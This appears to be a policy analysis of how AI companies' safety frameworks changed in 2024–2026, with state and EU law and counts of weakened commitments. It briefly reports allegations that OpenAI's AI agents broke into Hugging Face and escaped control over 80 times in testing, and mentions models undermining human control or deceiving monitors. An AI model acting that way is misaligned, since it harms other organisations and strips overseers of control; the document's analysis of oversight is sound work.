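The rating required several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to give only general answers on biological subjects that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. A fast classifier checked all the product's traffic for biology, and a slower reasoning model examined whatever the classifier flagged. OpenAI also scanned conversations for users trying to create a biological threat, so it could ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

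In OpenAI's tests on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was safe. The proportion of wrongly flagged answers may be quite different in ordinary use. OpenAI accepted these errors because it preferred blocking some safe answers to missing dangerous ones. It was building a less restricted version for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence, which would still refuse to help with weapons.

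According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ChatGPT Agent was the first product for which OpenAI relied on its safeguards to argue that it was safe. Previously, OpenAI could say that its models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof. OpenAI gave the same rating to its next major model, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

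Other companies acted too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices. All of these companies acted in the year when official enthusiasm for AI safety was at its lowest. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released their models with safeguards instead of holding them back, so neither case shows what a company would do if protecting the public required a long delay.

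### Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Zhu found that it strengthened 10 existing commitments, weakened six and added 11. Version 3.0 had weakened 17, strengthened seven and added eight.

The main addition in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. Google's existing thresholds are for models that could cause severe harm, and the new ones are for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. Once a model reaches either level, Google must assess the remaining risk and judge it acceptable before releasing the model externally.

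Google also raised the security it recommends for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, the new standard includes background checks on staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and 24-hour incident response. Anthropic had narrowed its own protections against insiders less than a year earlier.

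The GovAI reviewer called the update a meaningful improvement but found some of it vague. The new weapons threshold is identical to the old one except that it uses "significant" instead of "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference. Google also doesn't specify who can block a release or when it will consult outsiders.

Google keeps some of the discretion it had under version 3.0. It can still treat rival models' weak protections as a reason to release its own. It can also release a model above the new threshold for stealth if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. A lower threshold gives Google reason to look for problems earlier, but Google still decides how to respond.

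### Meta's two frameworks

Meta narrowed its first framework within two months. Zhu found that by 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced the February document with a different text under the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the leading models' abilities, and the replacement covers only those that exceed them. A company catching up with its rivals could therefore release a model as good as theirs without applying its framework. Meta made this change after Vance's speech and did not announce it, which would fit a political explanation, but a company that had fallen behind would also have had a commercial reason to make it.

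On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with a much longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, 13 stronger ones and 11 weaker ones, compared with 49 commitments in the earlier version. By count alone, this is the largest expansion of any framework in the study.

The most important commitment in the original framework is among the 11 that became weaker. In 2025, if tests showed that a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta's rule was "Do not release". The new rule is "Deploy with mitigations", which allows Meta to release such a model if it has strong additional evidence that the protections withstand deliberate attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta openly recorded the change in its list of revisions.

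The practical difference may be smaller than the two labels suggest. Under the 2025 text, staff also had to reduce the risk to moderate, so Meta could perhaps have released a well-protected model under either version. The new rule is close to OpenAI's 2023 rule, which allowed a release if the risk after safeguards was medium or below. It also roughly matches what Anthropic had done with Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent.

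Meta's new rule is riskier because the company has long argued for open models. Anthropic noted in its ASL-3 standard that a model with public weights may be unable to pass the required attack tests, because users can easily train the safeguards away. Meta will have to keep its most dangerous models closed if it applies its own condition strictly, but a loose reading of "deploy with mitigations" could let it release a model with protections that anyone can remove.

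### Current safeguards and future promises

This evidence is consistent with the political explanation, which does not predict that a change in Washington would make companies abandon every safeguard. In the earlier worked example, the benefit of keeping a promise fell from 22 to 14 when binding rules became unlikely, so the company dropped a pause commitment with an expected cost of 20. Suppose that filters and monitors are certain to cost the company only 10. It would keep them in both situations, because 10 is less than both 22 and 14.

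Karnofsky's account suggests that cost made a similar difference at Anthropic, which kept the safeguards it could afford and dropped the promises it couldn't.

The biological safeguards are an imperfect test, however, because they were affordable and officials approved of them. Comparing measures that differ in only one of these respects helps separate the two influences.

| | Measures officials supported | Measures officials disliked or had no use for |
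|---|---|---|
| For models the company already had | Filters against biological weapons: Anthropic and OpenAI put them into use | Testing for persuasion: OpenAI stopped requiring it; Google added a threshold for manipulation |
| For more capable future models | Security against foreign states: Anthropic reduced it to a recommendation | Pauses: Anthropic dropped its commitment; OpenAI kept one at its highest threshold |

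The left-hand column is more informative. Officials supported both measures, but Anthropic kept only the cheaper one, so cost explains the difference better than politics does. In the right-hand column, companies facing the same White House made opposite decisions. The political turn may have made it easier for companies to abandon promises about future models, but not all of them did.

One could object that several of these cases reflect promises companies made before the turn rather than their attitudes after it. Companies published most of the February frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards by October 2024, and OpenAI wrote that its biological protections built on more than a year of work. On this view, companies were finishing old projects in 2025, and their new decisions loosened their safety policies.

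The objection applies well to the February frameworks but less well to the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had both shown they were willing to rewrite an inconvenient commitment, and both revised their frameworks in the weeks or months before these releases. They could have raised the threshold or insisted on proof of danger, but they applied the safeguards while the evidence was still uncertain and the federal government was not asking them to. Fear of being blamed for a biological attack, which they would have under any president, may have been motive enough.

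Promises made before the turn also don't easily explain Google's new thresholds or most of Meta's 57 additions. Washington's return to oversight is an unlikely cause, since both companies published their revisions in April 2026, before Trump signed his June order and probably after months of drafting. By then, California and the EU had introduced legal duties for developers' frameworks, which gave companies a reason to write more commitments regardless of White House policy.

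## State and European law behind the frameworks

While the US federal government was removing duties from AI developers, the European Union, California and New York were turning safety frameworks into legal obligations. Their laws borrowed heavily from the companies' voluntary frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for all three. Legislators in California and New York wrote into their bills that leading developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough.

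Companies that wrote frameworks expecting regulation were therefore partly right, although it didn't come from Congress. It also covers less than some of them had hoped, because none of the three laws sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop.

### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
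| Who needs a framework | Developers of models with "systemic risk", with a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Who can read it | The EU's AI Office gets the full text; the public may get a summary | Everyone, apart from limited redactions | Everyone, apart from limited redactions |
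| Revisions | A changelog of how and why; a review at least every 12 months | A published justification within 30 days of a "material modification"; a yearly review | The same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and a developer that doesn't sign must prove its compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need the safety chapter. The Commission had to wait a year before it could demand information, inspect models or order recalls,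 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of the three texts. A signatory's framework must define tiers of risk, the safeguards needed at each tier and the criteria for acceptable risk, and estimate when the company will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, the company must decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and assess the model again. This resembles a pause commitment, except that the company defines "acceptable" itself. But the framework must be "state-of-the-art", which gives the Commission grounds to object to a weak one.

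California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe.

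SB 53 doesn't specify how strong safeguards must be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers must only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A separate California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal models confidential.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

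The framework duties in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now match California's almost word for word. However, New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so its requirements could grow without a new statute.

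### Who signed the European Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but none of the leading Chinese developers. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) named several large companies among the first signatories, and all of them are still on the list.

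xAI signed only the safety chapter. In the statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety, but it objected to other parts of the European rules as harmful to innovation. Its choice is awkward for the view that companies wanted to escape safety duties in particular, since xAI accepted those and refused the chapters on transparency and copyright.

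Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, and SB 53 applies to large developers whether or not they signed the Code.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Most of the large American developers signed anyway, within days of the White House's AI Action Plan. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and easier access to the European market evidently mattered more to these developers than the administration's disapproval.

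### Why liability can discourage promises

A company can't easily abandon a framework that the law requires. In 2024 OpenAI could have withdrawn its Preparedness Framework without breaking any American law on AI. Under SB 53, a large developer must keep a framework, justify material changes to it and avoid misleading claims about its compliance. Safety staff can report violations to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

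But California can also fine a company for breaking a promise that the law never required. Suppose a developer considers promising to have outsiders test every model before release, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have to skip a test once. At the maximum fine of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000. If the developer instead writes that it will use outside testers "where appropriate", the expected cost is close to zero. The vaguer wording still complies with SB 53, because the only thing the law requires on outside testing is that the developer describe its approach.

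The company in this example might do the same testing either way. In that case, liability would have made its framework vaguer without making its models less safe, but outsiders would have lost a way to check on the company. Even with a precise promise, Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that California requires to have a framework, so the fine alone is a poor explanation for a major retreat. None of Anthropic's published reasons for dropping its pause commitment concerned liability, and a long pause would have cost it far more than $1 million. Lawyers may worry more about the publicity and other lawsuits that an admitted violation could bring.

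European fines are large enough to matter, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face one of €600 million. A signatory can't protect itself simply by promising very little, because a framework that falls below the state of the art may itself breach the Code. The rules therefore discourage weak promises too, at least if the Commission is willing to judge a framework's quality.

### Revisions made around the laws' start dates

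Several companies have adapted their frameworks to the laws. xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and made it mostly stricter. The revision replaced the company's "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a name close to the statute's term.

xAI's next revision, on 30 June 2026, came a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. According to Zhu, the new version replaced xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase from the European Code. The old limit was undemanding, but anyone could check it. The new wording sounds more rigorous and leaves xAI to decide what is acceptable.

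Microsoft is the clearest case of a company cutting a promise back to the legal minimum. In 2025 it promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. The European Code and SB 53 both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month schedule under either.

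European law also helps to explain why Google added a "harmful manipulation" threshold in September 2025. The Code, which the Commission had published two months earlier, requires signatories to assess that risk. This explains Google's decision better than a difference of opinion between its safety team and OpenAI's. OpenAI signed the Code too, so it must assess manipulation for the European market even though it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

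Zhu's figures suggest that companies wrote more new commitments after SB 53 took effect, but kept loosening old ones. The weakening share was 78% in six revisions before 1 January 2026 and 72% in six revisions after it. The number of new commitments rose from 52 to 121, although Meta's revision accounts for 57 of the 121. The two groups include different companies, and companies made some of the later revisions partly in response to European law, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SB 53.

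### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company now has one document for its legal duties and another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for its voluntary commitments. A company might separate the two for innocent reasons, since lawyers need precise and stable wording, while a safety team may want to set ambitious goals that it could miss.

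The separation can also make a retreat harder to see. Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained plans for security audits, which the company expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its controls, and attacks by renowned outside specialists. Version 3.0 dropped these plans. Zhu found their closest surviving equivalent in the compliance document, where Anthropic writes that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic did not mention the connection between the dropped plans and that document in its explanation of version 3.0.

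Moving a commitment into the compliance document may give it more legal force, since Anthropic wrote that document to satisfy regulators. But the new wording is less specific, so a violation would be harder to prove.

The thresholds in the compliance document haven't stayed fixed either. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic made the AI research threshold in its voluntary policy harder to reach, and sixteen days later it revised the compliance document to match. SB 53 may require a company to justify such a change, but it doesn't forbid one. Anthropic has also removed the three earlier versions of the compliance document from its website, so outsiders can read its list of changes but can't compare the texts.

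Two parts of SB 53 limit how much a company can protect itself by keeping separate documents. The statute defines a framework as written procedures for managing catastrophic risks, without mentioning a title, so a prosecutor could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is also a framework. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. No court has yet decided how either provision applies to a company with two documents.

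### Enforcement so far

California's first major lawsuit over a developer's safety promises relies mainly on older law. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

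The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The complaint's opening page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. But hundreds of agents could attack another company for days without triggering SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer's monitors can also count, but only if it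 materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

The case weakens the argument that SB 53 made safety promises legally risky. Companies already faced lawsuits for misleading the public about safety in any document. If California wins, developers will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

There is less evidence from elsewhere, since by early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only four months and New York's law had not yet taken effect. xAI may become a test of the European rules, because the Code requires a changelog for every update and xAI has published none. It may have given changelogs to the AI Office privately, which the Code allows.

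### Federal action against the state laws

Trump's order against state AI laws has had little visible effect on California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. He signed it on 11 December 2025, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted. Anthropic and xAI published compliance documents in the three weeks after the order, so they evidently didn't expect it to stop SB 53.

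Industry pressure is the more likely reason New York weakened its law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to technology companies' objections. The resulting law resembled California's, which the White House also opposed.

Federal inaction may have encouraged the states. Hochul complained that the federal government "lags behind". When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California legislators had tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, while Biden was president, so their interest predates the political turn. But the turn gave both governors an argument for acting, and some commitments that companies added in 2026 may be an indirect result.

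The federal government could still limit SB 53 in two ways. Congress could pass a law that overrides it. The administration could also act without Congress, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Agencies could write terms into their AI contracts that a developer couldn't meet while obeying California's law.

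## What counts of framework changes show

When developers revised their safety frameworks, they loosened about three existing commitments for every one they tightened, and the proportion was no higher after January 2025 than before. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found this in a September 2026 study that traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next. Counting changes this way guards against picking convenient cases, as when a critic of the industry cites Anthropic's lost pause commitment or a defender cites Google's new thresholds.

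### How Zhu counted

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment was any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, however loosely, so "we will" and "we may" both counted. The comparison produced 710 entries, of which 173 were commitments that appeared only in the later version. The other 537 were existing commitments, and companies had materially changed 306 of them.

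To judge the direction of a change, Zhu ranked wording by strength, with "must" and "will" at the top, then "aim to", then "may", then "recommend". Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a company went from "will" to "aim to", tested for fewer risks, raised a threshold or disclosed less. Deleting an item from a list that began with "including" was a material change, because the list defined what the company had to cover, but Zhu didn't count deletions from lists that began with "for example".

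Companies weakened 230 (75%) of the 306 commitments they changed, counting removals and relocations as weakening. Only eight of the 230 were relocated, either to a companion document or to a list of recommendations.

When a company tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu counted the change as weakening, which raised the share of changes counted as weakened. There were 54 of these mixed changes, including Meta's switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The share is 70% without them and would be about 58% if they all counted as strengthened, so weakening was more common than strengthening either way.

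### The figures before and after January 2025

Zhu didn't test for an effect of the political turn, but the study's tables allow a rough comparison.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | Weakening share | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 57 | 47 | 82% | 22 |
| **All of 2024** | **57** | **47** | **82%** | **22** |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 32 | 30 | 94% | 10 |
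| Google, September 2025 | 23 | 17 | 74% | 8 |
| xAI, three revisions in 2025 | 32 | 19 | 59% | 12 |
| **All of 2025** | **87** | **66** | **76%** | **30** |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 60 | 56 | 93% | 26 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 24 | 11 | 46% | 57 |
| Google, April 2026 | 16 | 6 | 38% | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 34 | 24 | 71% | 10 |
| Naver, July 2026 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 9 |
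| **All of 2026** | **162** | **117** | **72%** | **121** |

(Zhu's tables disagree by one change for Google's 2025 revision, which makes no real difference.)

After January 2025, the share fell from 82% to 76% and then to 72%. It should have risen if the political turn had made companies much more willing to loosen their frameworks. The share also falls if each revision counts equally, however many changes it contained, from 82% to 71% and then to 65%.

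The number of weakened commitments rose from 47 in 2024 to 66 in 2025 and 117 in 2026, but the number of revisions in the table also rose, from one to five to six. A company could not weaken a framework it had not yet published.

Naver, a Korean internet company, is the only developer in the table based outside the United States. The political explanation predicts less loosening abroad, yet Naver's share of loosening changes, 73%, is almost the same as the 72% for the other companies that year. Among other promises, Naver dropped its stated aim of evaluating its models every quarter. The comparison is weak because it rests on 15 changes and the only 2024 text available in English is a summary page. American policy may also affect Naver indirectly if Naver watches what American developers do.

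### Limits of the comparison

The "before" period covers only one revision by one company. By a standard statistical estimate, 47 weakened commitments out of 57 changed is consistent with an underlying rate between about 71% and 90%. The later figures of 76% and 72% both fall within that range, so there is no good evidence of a real decline either. The range is probably too narrow, because a company decides on many changes together, so they aren't independent.

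Anthropic is also the only company with changes both before and after the turn, and the share of its changes that weakened commitments rose from 82% to 93%. This comparison is the most favourable to the political explanation because it holds the company constant. But the increase depends on very few changes. If Anthropic had strengthened six of the 56 commitments it weakened in 2026, the share would have been 83%, about the same as before.

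More work on the same documents would not provide a better baseline. The seven developers made 19 labelled revisions, and Zhu left seven of these revisions out of the main count, all from 2025 or 2026. Tracing them could move the later figures in either direction, because they include Google's expansion of its framework two weeks after the inauguration and Anthropic's two rounds of loosening in the spring of 2025. Zhu did trace one, Anthropic's version 3.1, as a check on the method, and found four weakened commitments and none strengthened.

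There is also no group of companies unaffected by the political turn, so nobody knows what the weakening share would have been without it. If new laws in California and Europe would have reduced the share to 60% by 2026, but politics pushed it back up to 72%, the table would look the same as it does now even though politics had a large effect. This example is hypothetical, but the laws did give companies a reason to write firmer procedures in the same period.

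The weakening share also excludes commitments that a company left unchanged. In February 2025, xAI changed only one of its 42 commitments, but its weakening share was 100% because it weakened that one. Dividing the number of weakened commitments by the total number in the earlier version instead gives 64% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. The 2025 figure is low because xAI made two very small revisions that year. Without xAI, it is 64%, the same as in 2024.

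The weakening share also leaves out the 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakened commitments make up about 48% of all changes, and 59%, 56% and 41% in the three years. This makes the period after the turn look better, but a new commitment may not be worth as much as the one it replaces. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it added promises to publish reports and set public goals, so a simple count would show one loss and several gains.

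Finally, language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu individually checked 244 of them and later re-examined 249 where repeat runs had produced different codes, but no second person coded the changes independently. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models produced weakening shares of 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. That gap is nearly as large as the difference between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic made all the models, and more than a third of the changes were to its own policies. Nothing suggests that this biased the codes in the company's favour, since its revisions have some of the highest weakening shares in the table, but using human coders would remove the doubt.

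### What companies told readers about the changes

For each change, Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned about it. Companies clearly announced 36% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the subject but didn't make clear what had changed or in which direction. They didn't mention the remaining 30%. These figures exclude xAI, which published no accounts of its revisions.

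Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Almost all of this difference comes from vague announcements, because companies left out similar shares of each entirely (33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones). When companies loosened a commitment, they were more likely to write that they had "adjusted" it than to leave it out.

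Long explanations did not ensure that companies announced changes clearly. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain its February 2026 rewrite but did not clearly announce 67% of the changes. Google explained its April 2026 revision in 358 words, divided into six items, and did not clearly announce 48% of the changes. The reliable way to disclose changes was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the one that removed the pause commitment.

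Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that the people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the details. That would explain why announcements are patchy, but not why they are clearer about good news. This pattern fits better with research on organisations that advertise the formal rules they adopt and say less about relaxing them. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to mislead.

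Companies announced weakened commitments less clearly after January 2025, although the weakening share did not change. According to the counts in Zhu's tables, Anthropic failed to clearly announce 45% of the commitments it weakened in its 2024 revision. The figure was 77% for the 2025 revisions by OpenAI and Google, and 78% for the five 2026 revisions that came with an account of the changes. Anthropic's own figure rose to 77%.

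This is hard to attribute to the political turn. If anything, the turn should have made companies more open, because a company that expects less criticism for a retreat has less reason to obscure it. A more ordinary explanation is that the format of the accounts changed. Anthropic itemised its changes in 2024 but wrote a long essay in 2026. The coders also disagreed most on this question. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

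### SaferAI's scores

The share of changes that weaken a framework measures the direction of change, not the quality of the result. A demanding policy can lose several commitments and still be stricter than a vague one that never changes. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has tried to measure quality with the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied to twelve frameworks.

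The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the average of its scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups. OpenAI followed with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score a little over 50%, about three times the median of 18%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

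These scores can't show whether frameworks became worse after the political turn, because they cover only one point in time. For Anthropic, SaferAI rated version 2.2, which came before the company removed its pause commitment. SaferAI also rated companies in 2024, but it gave credit then for research papers and reports on individual models as well as frameworks, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. SaferAI also gives companies credit for having a process, even a poor one. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, though it published its reasoning, so readers can check that score.

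### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published that July, makes the strongest claim that companies have retreated. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. The report concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers objected to promises that depend on what competitors do, which they thought would encourage a race to the bottom. Their objection suggests that competition explains the retreat at least as much as the political change in Washington does.

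The finding is fair for Anthropic but needs qualifying for OpenAI, which added a competitor clause and kept a promise to halt development at its highest threshold. METR's 2025 survey listed all four companies among the eight whose policies contained conditions for halting development. A yes-or-no check like this can't show whether a promise has been weakened, which may explain some of the difference.

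The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises open models. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but the claim about pauses is easy to check against the companies' own documents.

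The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) reports reviewers' letter grades, which can be compared with Zhu's counts. The table shows only the grades for safety frameworks.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Weakening share of the revision in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 93% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No revision |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 38% |
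| Meta | D+ | C- | 46% |
| xAI | D+ | D | 25% |

Anthropic's grade rose even though it weakened almost every commitment it changed, including the one the reviewers cared about most. Grades fell for Google and xAI, which strengthened more commitments than they weakened. The reviewers praised Anthropic for detailed thresholds, outside reviews of its risk reports and a named officer responsible for the policy. In the same report, the institute urged the company to reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause.

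The four grades that changed moved by only one step each, and some of that may be noise. Two reviewers left the panel between editions, another joined, and each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. But the mismatch is too consistent to ignore. The reviewers judged the quality of each company's whole framework, including the material it had added, while Zhu's share measures only what happened to the old commitments.

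### Why counts and headline cases point in different directions

In a count of framework changes, Anthropic's promise to stop training a dangerous model until the company had secured it has the same weight as Microsoft's schedule for reviewing its framework.

Whether Meta's 2026 revision tightened or loosened its framework depends on how much weight each change gets. Meta weakened 11 existing commitments and strengthened 13, so by count it tightened the framework slightly. But one of the 11 was its rule against releasing high-risk models. If that change counts as much as three ordinary ones, the two sides are equal, and if it counts for more, Meta loosened its framework overall. Most readers would probably weight it more heavily than that, though it was also one of the mixed changes.

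xAI's thresholds are another case where a few lines matter more than their number. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and xAI's next framework, published that August, no longer contained them. The timing suggests that a model reaching a threshold can be a stronger motive for deleting it than anything a politician says.

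Headline cases have the opposite weakness, because people notice them for being dramatic and then look for a dramatic cause. The most famous retreat of the period, Anthropic's weakening of its pause commitment, began in October 2024, three months before Trump took office, though it is usually dated to 2026. In 2023 the company had promised to pause whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. The October 2024 revision replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", with a pause only as a later resort. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

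The flat share of weakening changes and the dramatic cases can both be accurate. In any year, companies may weaken most of the commitments they revise, because the first version of a policy tends to promise more than the company later wants to deliver. The political turn could then have affected which promises they gave up but not how many, and a count of all changes would not show that.

### A study that could answer the question better

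A better study would compare different kinds of commitment instead of different years. Before looking at how companies changed their commitments, coders would rate each one on how much it could cost or delay the company, and on whether the Trump administration supported it, opposed it or took no interest. They would then compare commitments with similar costs and delays but different levels of administration support, to separate the effect of politics from that of competition.

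Suppose, with invented figures, that companies weakened 40% of the expensive commitments that officials supported and 70% of those that officials opposed. Competition could explain 40% in both groups, and politics would be a plausible explanation for the other 30 points. If the same gap already existed in Anthropic's 2024 revision, politics would be a much less plausible explanation. Zhu has released the full coding sheet, which sorts the commitments by subject, so other researchers could use it to begin this work.

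The coders should be people who don't know which company wrote a passage or when, and experts should weight the commitments by importance. The study should also include the seven revisions missing from Zhu's main count and continue into 2027, by when companies will have had time to respond to Washington's renewed interest in oversight. All of this would be easier if the law required companies to list every material change and its direction, as Zhu proposes.

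Even this study would have only one revision from before the turn, and published texts can't show why a company changed its mind. Dated internal drafts would be more direct evidence. If OpenAI's staff had written the competitor clause in the autumn of 2024, for example, the new administration could not have prompted it, though it might still have made the company more comfortable publishing it.
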